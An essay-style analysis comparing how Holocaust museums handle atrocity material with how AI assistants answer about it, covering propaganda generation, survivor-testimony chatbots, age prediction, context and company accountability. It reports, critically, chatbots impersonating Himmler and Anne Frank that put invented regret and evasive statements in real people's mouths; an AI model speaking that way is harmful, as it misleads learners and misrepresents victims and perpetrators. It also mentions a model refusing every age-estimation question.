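When a teacher asks for help with a Nazi poster from 1937, the assistant adds only an explanation, because the poster already exists and anyone can find it. When someone asks for a new poster in the same style, the assistant would be creating propaganda if it complied.

German practice depends on a fixed stock of material. The list of reserved films has 44 titles, and a speaker can prepare for each one. An assistant could produce new propaganda of the same kind in minutes, written in current slang and aimed at people who are alive now. A newly generated poster would also lack the historical value of an original, which is evidence of what the Nazis told the public.

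Annotation works for propaganda that an assistant quotes, but not for new propaganda that it writes, because anyone can remove the notes. Someone who cuts them out of the annotated *Mein Kampf* gets a text that was already on the internet, whereas deleting an assistant's notes from a new antisemitic leaflet leaves a leaflet that didn't exist before.

Serious fiction about Nazis needs Nazis who speak convincingly, so an assistant that refused to write anything they say would be useless to novelists and screenwriters. It could instead consider whether a passage would still work as propaganda if someone posted it on its own. A father's rant at dinner, with his daughter interrupting, mostly wouldn't, but a polished pamphlet would, even if the user says a character wrote it. A film's art department that needs posters for a set can usually get real ones from an archive.

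### Recorded and imitated witnesses

Museums already have something that looks like a chatbot. In the USC Shoah Foundation's Dimensions in Testimony, visitors put questions to a survivor on a screen. The foundation films each survivor answering about 1,000 questions and stores every answer as a separate clip. PBS's *How technology helps preserve the testimony of Holocaust survivors* puts the recordings at 16 to 20 hours per person. Software matches a visitor's question to the closest answer. It doesn't generate anything, and more than a dozen museums use it, according to Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*.

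The software can pick the wrong clip, so a survivor may seem to answer a question nobody asked them. But the words are always the survivor's own. If no clip fits, the visitor sees the survivor ask them to rephrase the question or decline to comment.

A chatbot that imitates a real person composes new sentences in that person's name. *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) discusses two such imitations that went wrong. In 2023, a chatbot playing Heinrich Himmler said that his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he had come to regret them. Another chatbot, made for schools, played Anne Frank, the Jewish teenager who kept a diary in hiding and died at Bergen-Belsen. When a user asked who was to blame for her death, it replied, "Instead of focusing on blame, let's remember the importance of learning from the past."

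Kozlovski and Makhortykh point out that a teacher might also prefer to talk about lessons for today. That defends the content of the answer, but not giving it as Anne Frank. Her diary ends three days before her arrest, so she left no written view of her own death, and any answer about it in her voice is invented.

The Washington museum's rule against simulations seems to cover such chatbots. Its guidelines, as the Georgia Commission on the Holocaust reproduces them, warn that students often forget the purpose of the lesson during simulations. Echoes & Reflections' *Why Simulation Activities Should Not Be Used* (2023) describes real lessons in which teachers made some students wear a yellow star for a day and stand at the back of the class.

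A student who talks to an imitation of a victim isn't playing the victim, so the rule doesn't strictly apply. But the museum's main reason for it still holds, because someone who has chatted with "Anne Frank" for half an hour may well feel that they know what she went through.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh are more permissive. They take five conditions that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed for any digital imitation of a real person and apply them to a hypothetical imitation of a Holocaust survivor.

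| Condition | Kozlovski and Makhortykh's view |
|---|---|
| The situation doesn't require the real person | Largely met, since soon no survivors will be alive |
| Informed consent | Hard to meet, because nobody can predict what the imitation will say |
| Some positive value | Probably met, but the benefits should outweigh the risks |
| Openness about what it is | Largely met in museums and classrooms, if users can tell real testimony from generated text |
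| Steps to reduce harm | Possible, but they take a lot of work |

Their case for trying is strongest for older survivors such as Primo Levi, who wrote a great deal but died before anyone could film them in this way. Existing projects favour people who were children during the war.

Consent is the biggest obstacle. Eva Kor, who survived medical experiments at Auschwitz, recorded answers for Dimensions in Testimony in 2016 and died in 2019. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether an imitation of her should give opinions on the genocide in Rwanda. The statement she signed in 1995, "In my own name, I forgive all Nazis," suggests that it shouldn't, because she took care to forgive only on her own behalf.

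They also suggest safeguards, such as having an imitation refer to the survivor in the third person, say when it is going beyond the testimony, forget earlier conversations, and avoid asking users questions. They repeatedly admit that these measures would make the experience less immersive, which would be an advantage by the Washington museum's standard.

With all these safeguards, the imitation just quotes a survivor and names the source, which a general assistant can already do. If a pupil asks it to "be Anne Frank", the assistant can decline the role, quote her diary with the date of the entry, and explain in its own words how she died. Dimensions in Testimony can't supply answers that a survivor never gave, and an assistant shouldn't try to.

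### Not knowing who is asking

A museum guard can see that a visitor is eight years old or crying. An assistant has only what the user types or says and what the company can infer from the account.

OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026, using signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when someone uses it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) states that the company defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident, but gives no error rate. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August, OpenAI has automatically moved users it believes to be under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens. This version may reduce graphic violence, among other things. Adults placed there by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

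The system has mistaken minors for adults and adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that the system at times classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million young people. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported in October 2026 that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode.

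Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, where they tried to detect minors using only the text of artificial dialogues in Chinese. Their best method found about 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the adults.

Even with those rates, the method would put many adults in teen mode, because most users are adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, which is about the proportion on ChatGPT. The method would find 90 of them and also flag about 56 adults, so more than a third of the people in teen mode would be adults. The real share might be lower, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose adults who were easy to confuse with teenagers. People aren't reliable judges either. Fifty adults who read 40 of the dialogues, many chosen for difficulty, were right 73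 percent of the time.

A user's voice can be an unreliable guide to whether they are a child. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models, none of them among today's strongest, on recordings of children aged about 5 to 11. Depending on the model and the recordings, between 2.5 and 42.5 percent of the answers put a child's age over 13. Repeated attempts made at least one error more likely. In one set of tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong only 6 percent of the time, but after 27 tries per child it had misjudged two-thirds of the children at least once.

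Stewart and colleagues partly solved the problem by accepting someone as over 13 only if the model both answered yes and separately estimated an age of at least 13. This brought the error rate below 3 percent in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. They note that none of the laws they reviewed sets an acceptable error rate.

Museums don't check ages either. They rely partly on the arrangement of their galleries to control what younger visitors see, and an assistant can arrange its answers in a similar way. If the first answer is plain and complete enough for a 13-year-old, it matters less whether the system has guessed the user's age correctly. The danger is that a developer will make the teen version safe by making it vague. Nobody seems to have tested how ChatGPT for Teens answers a question about Babi Yar.

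Not knowing who the user is makes offering harder details on request less effective, but it makes tiered access unworkable. An archive can ask a historian for a letter from a university, or a son for proof that he is the victim's son. In a chat, anyone can type "I am a researcher" without proof. The assistant should therefore send people who need restricted material to an archive that can check who they are.

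### No room, no order, no exit

At the Virginia Holocaust Museum, visitors question a recording of a survivor in a 46-seat theatre. Reflector News' *Dimensions in Testimony* reports that they raise a hand and a moderator repeats the question into a microphone. The moderator can rephrase a clumsy question and will notice if someone is upset. PBS reports that in Illinois, the audience watches a short film about the survivor's life before asking questions.

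An assistant's developer controls none of this. Someone may ask about the gas chambers while riding a bus, between questions about a recipe and a football score, without ever having heard about Jewish life before the war. That makes it hard to present people before numbers, or life before persecution. An assistant can add a sentence about who the victims were, which is much less than the whole room a gallery can give them.

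Curators also rely on neighbouring exhibits for context, since a perpetrator's photograph looks different beside a family portrait. A user can copy one paragraph or picture out of a chat without its context, so the assistant has to put the essential facts in the sentence itself. "The SS photographed these women shortly before shooting them" is more likely to keep its context when copied than a neutral description followed by a separate note.

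A conversation with an assistant also has no set end, unlike a museum visit. A museum closes in the evening, and visitors usually leave through a last room. An assistant that finishes each answer by offering more detail could lead a distressed person from one killing to the next at two in the morning. OpenAI now gives teenagers more frequent reminders to take a break, and lets them or their parents set hours when ChatGPT isn't available. For atrocities, a simpler measure would be to offer more disturbing details once and not repeat the offer unless the user asks.

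But a museum's control of the room isn't always good for the visitor. Unlike a pupil on a school trip, someone alone with an assistant can stop without embarrassment, ask what a word means, or come back the next day. Museums don't fully control the order in which people see material either, since visitors skip rooms and photograph single exhibits with their phones. The museums' practices are less effective when an assistant can't set that order, but they are still useful.

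### Answers at once, in vast numbers

Curators can discuss a caption for months and show it to historians and survivors before anybody else reads it. An assistant writes an answer in seconds, and usually only one person sees it.

An AI assistant gives too many answers for people to review each one. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. If only one in 10,000 of them asked a single question about an atrocity each week, ChatGPT would give 100,000 answers. If a historian needed five minutes to check each one, the work would require more than 200 full-time historians. If one answer in a hundred contained an invented detail, users would receive 1,000 such answers every week.

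A test of the assistant can also go out of date without anyone noticing. While Stewart and colleagues were collecting data, OpenAI replaced one of the models they were testing. The new model refused every question about whether a child was over 13 or 18, so the earlier results couldn't be used to predict its behavior. In another case, a software fault garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini, which took a 7-year-old for a 48-year-old. Neither failure produced an error message. If a memorial checks an assistant's answers in the spring, the model it tested might be gone by the summer.

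Speed also has advantages. A developer can correct a common error for all users at once, whereas a wrong date in a printed guidebook stays in every copy. Before releasing a model, a developer can also test it with thousands of questions about Babi Yar in many languages, which is more testing than any museum can do for a gallery.

Experts therefore can't approve every answer the way curators approve every text, but developers can recover some of the benefit. They could borrow from Dimensions in Testimony, whose software responds immediately with answers that survivors recorded in advance. Historians could write and approve short accounts of the few hundred events people ask about most, and an assistant could base its answers on them. For everything else, experts could review a random sample of answers and repeat the review whenever the model changes. This wouldn't catch every mistake about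 small massacres like the one in Liubar, which are the events an assistant is most likely to get wrong.

### Answering to a company

A museum exhibition is open to public scrutiny in a way that a private conversation with an AI assistant is not. When Haredi visitors objected to photographs at Yad Vashem, both they and a survivor who wanted the photographs to stay up knew whom to write to, and they argued in newspapers about an exhibition that anyone could see. If an assistant gives a family a false account of a grandfather's death, nobody else may know, and the family can complain only to a company.

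AI companies consult outsiders but can overrule them. In January 2026, the members of OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed a planned mode for erotic chats, The Decoder reports. The company had already told them it intended to go ahead. In March it postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. A board of historians advising on atrocity material would be in the same position if it had the same powers.

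Museums also face political pressure, as Yad Vashem and Rwanda's memorials have. An assistant's developer has no national story to protect, and may find it easier to describe a crime the same way in Russian and in Ukrainian. But survivors and descendants have long had some say in museums, often after a struggle, and they have almost none over chatbots.

Consultation is weaker for AI assistants than for museums, mainly because companies haven't set it up. A company could do so without giving up control of its product. It could let a panel of historians and descendants examine samples of answers about atrocities and publish what they find, and commit to replying in writing. It could also give families a way to report false statements about a named relative, and stop its assistant from impersonating a victim when relatives object.

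### What museum websites have in common with assistants

Museums have put much of their material online, where they also can't tell who is asking or control what people see first. Anyone can ask questions of the recording of Eva Kor on the USC Shoah Foundation's website, without a theatre or moderator. A search engine can take a ten-year-old straight to a photograph of a mass grave, without any of the curators' introductions. If museums accept this, they can hardly object to an assistant on the same grounds.

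| | Gallery | Museum website | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff see who is looking? | Yes | No | No, but software may guess |
| Who decides the order? | Mostly the curator | Mostly the user | Mostly the user |
| Does someone check each item first? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Does everyone get the same text? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it produce new scenes or speeches? | No | No | Yes |
| Who deals with complaints? | The museum | The museum | A company |

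This reply works only for the first two rows, which describe the internet in general. Every reader of a museum's web page sees the same text, so a historian can find a mistake, cite it and ask for a correction. Two people who ask an assistant the same question may get different answers, and a mistake in one answer may never appear again. An assistant that links to the museum's page gives its users at least one text that other people can check.
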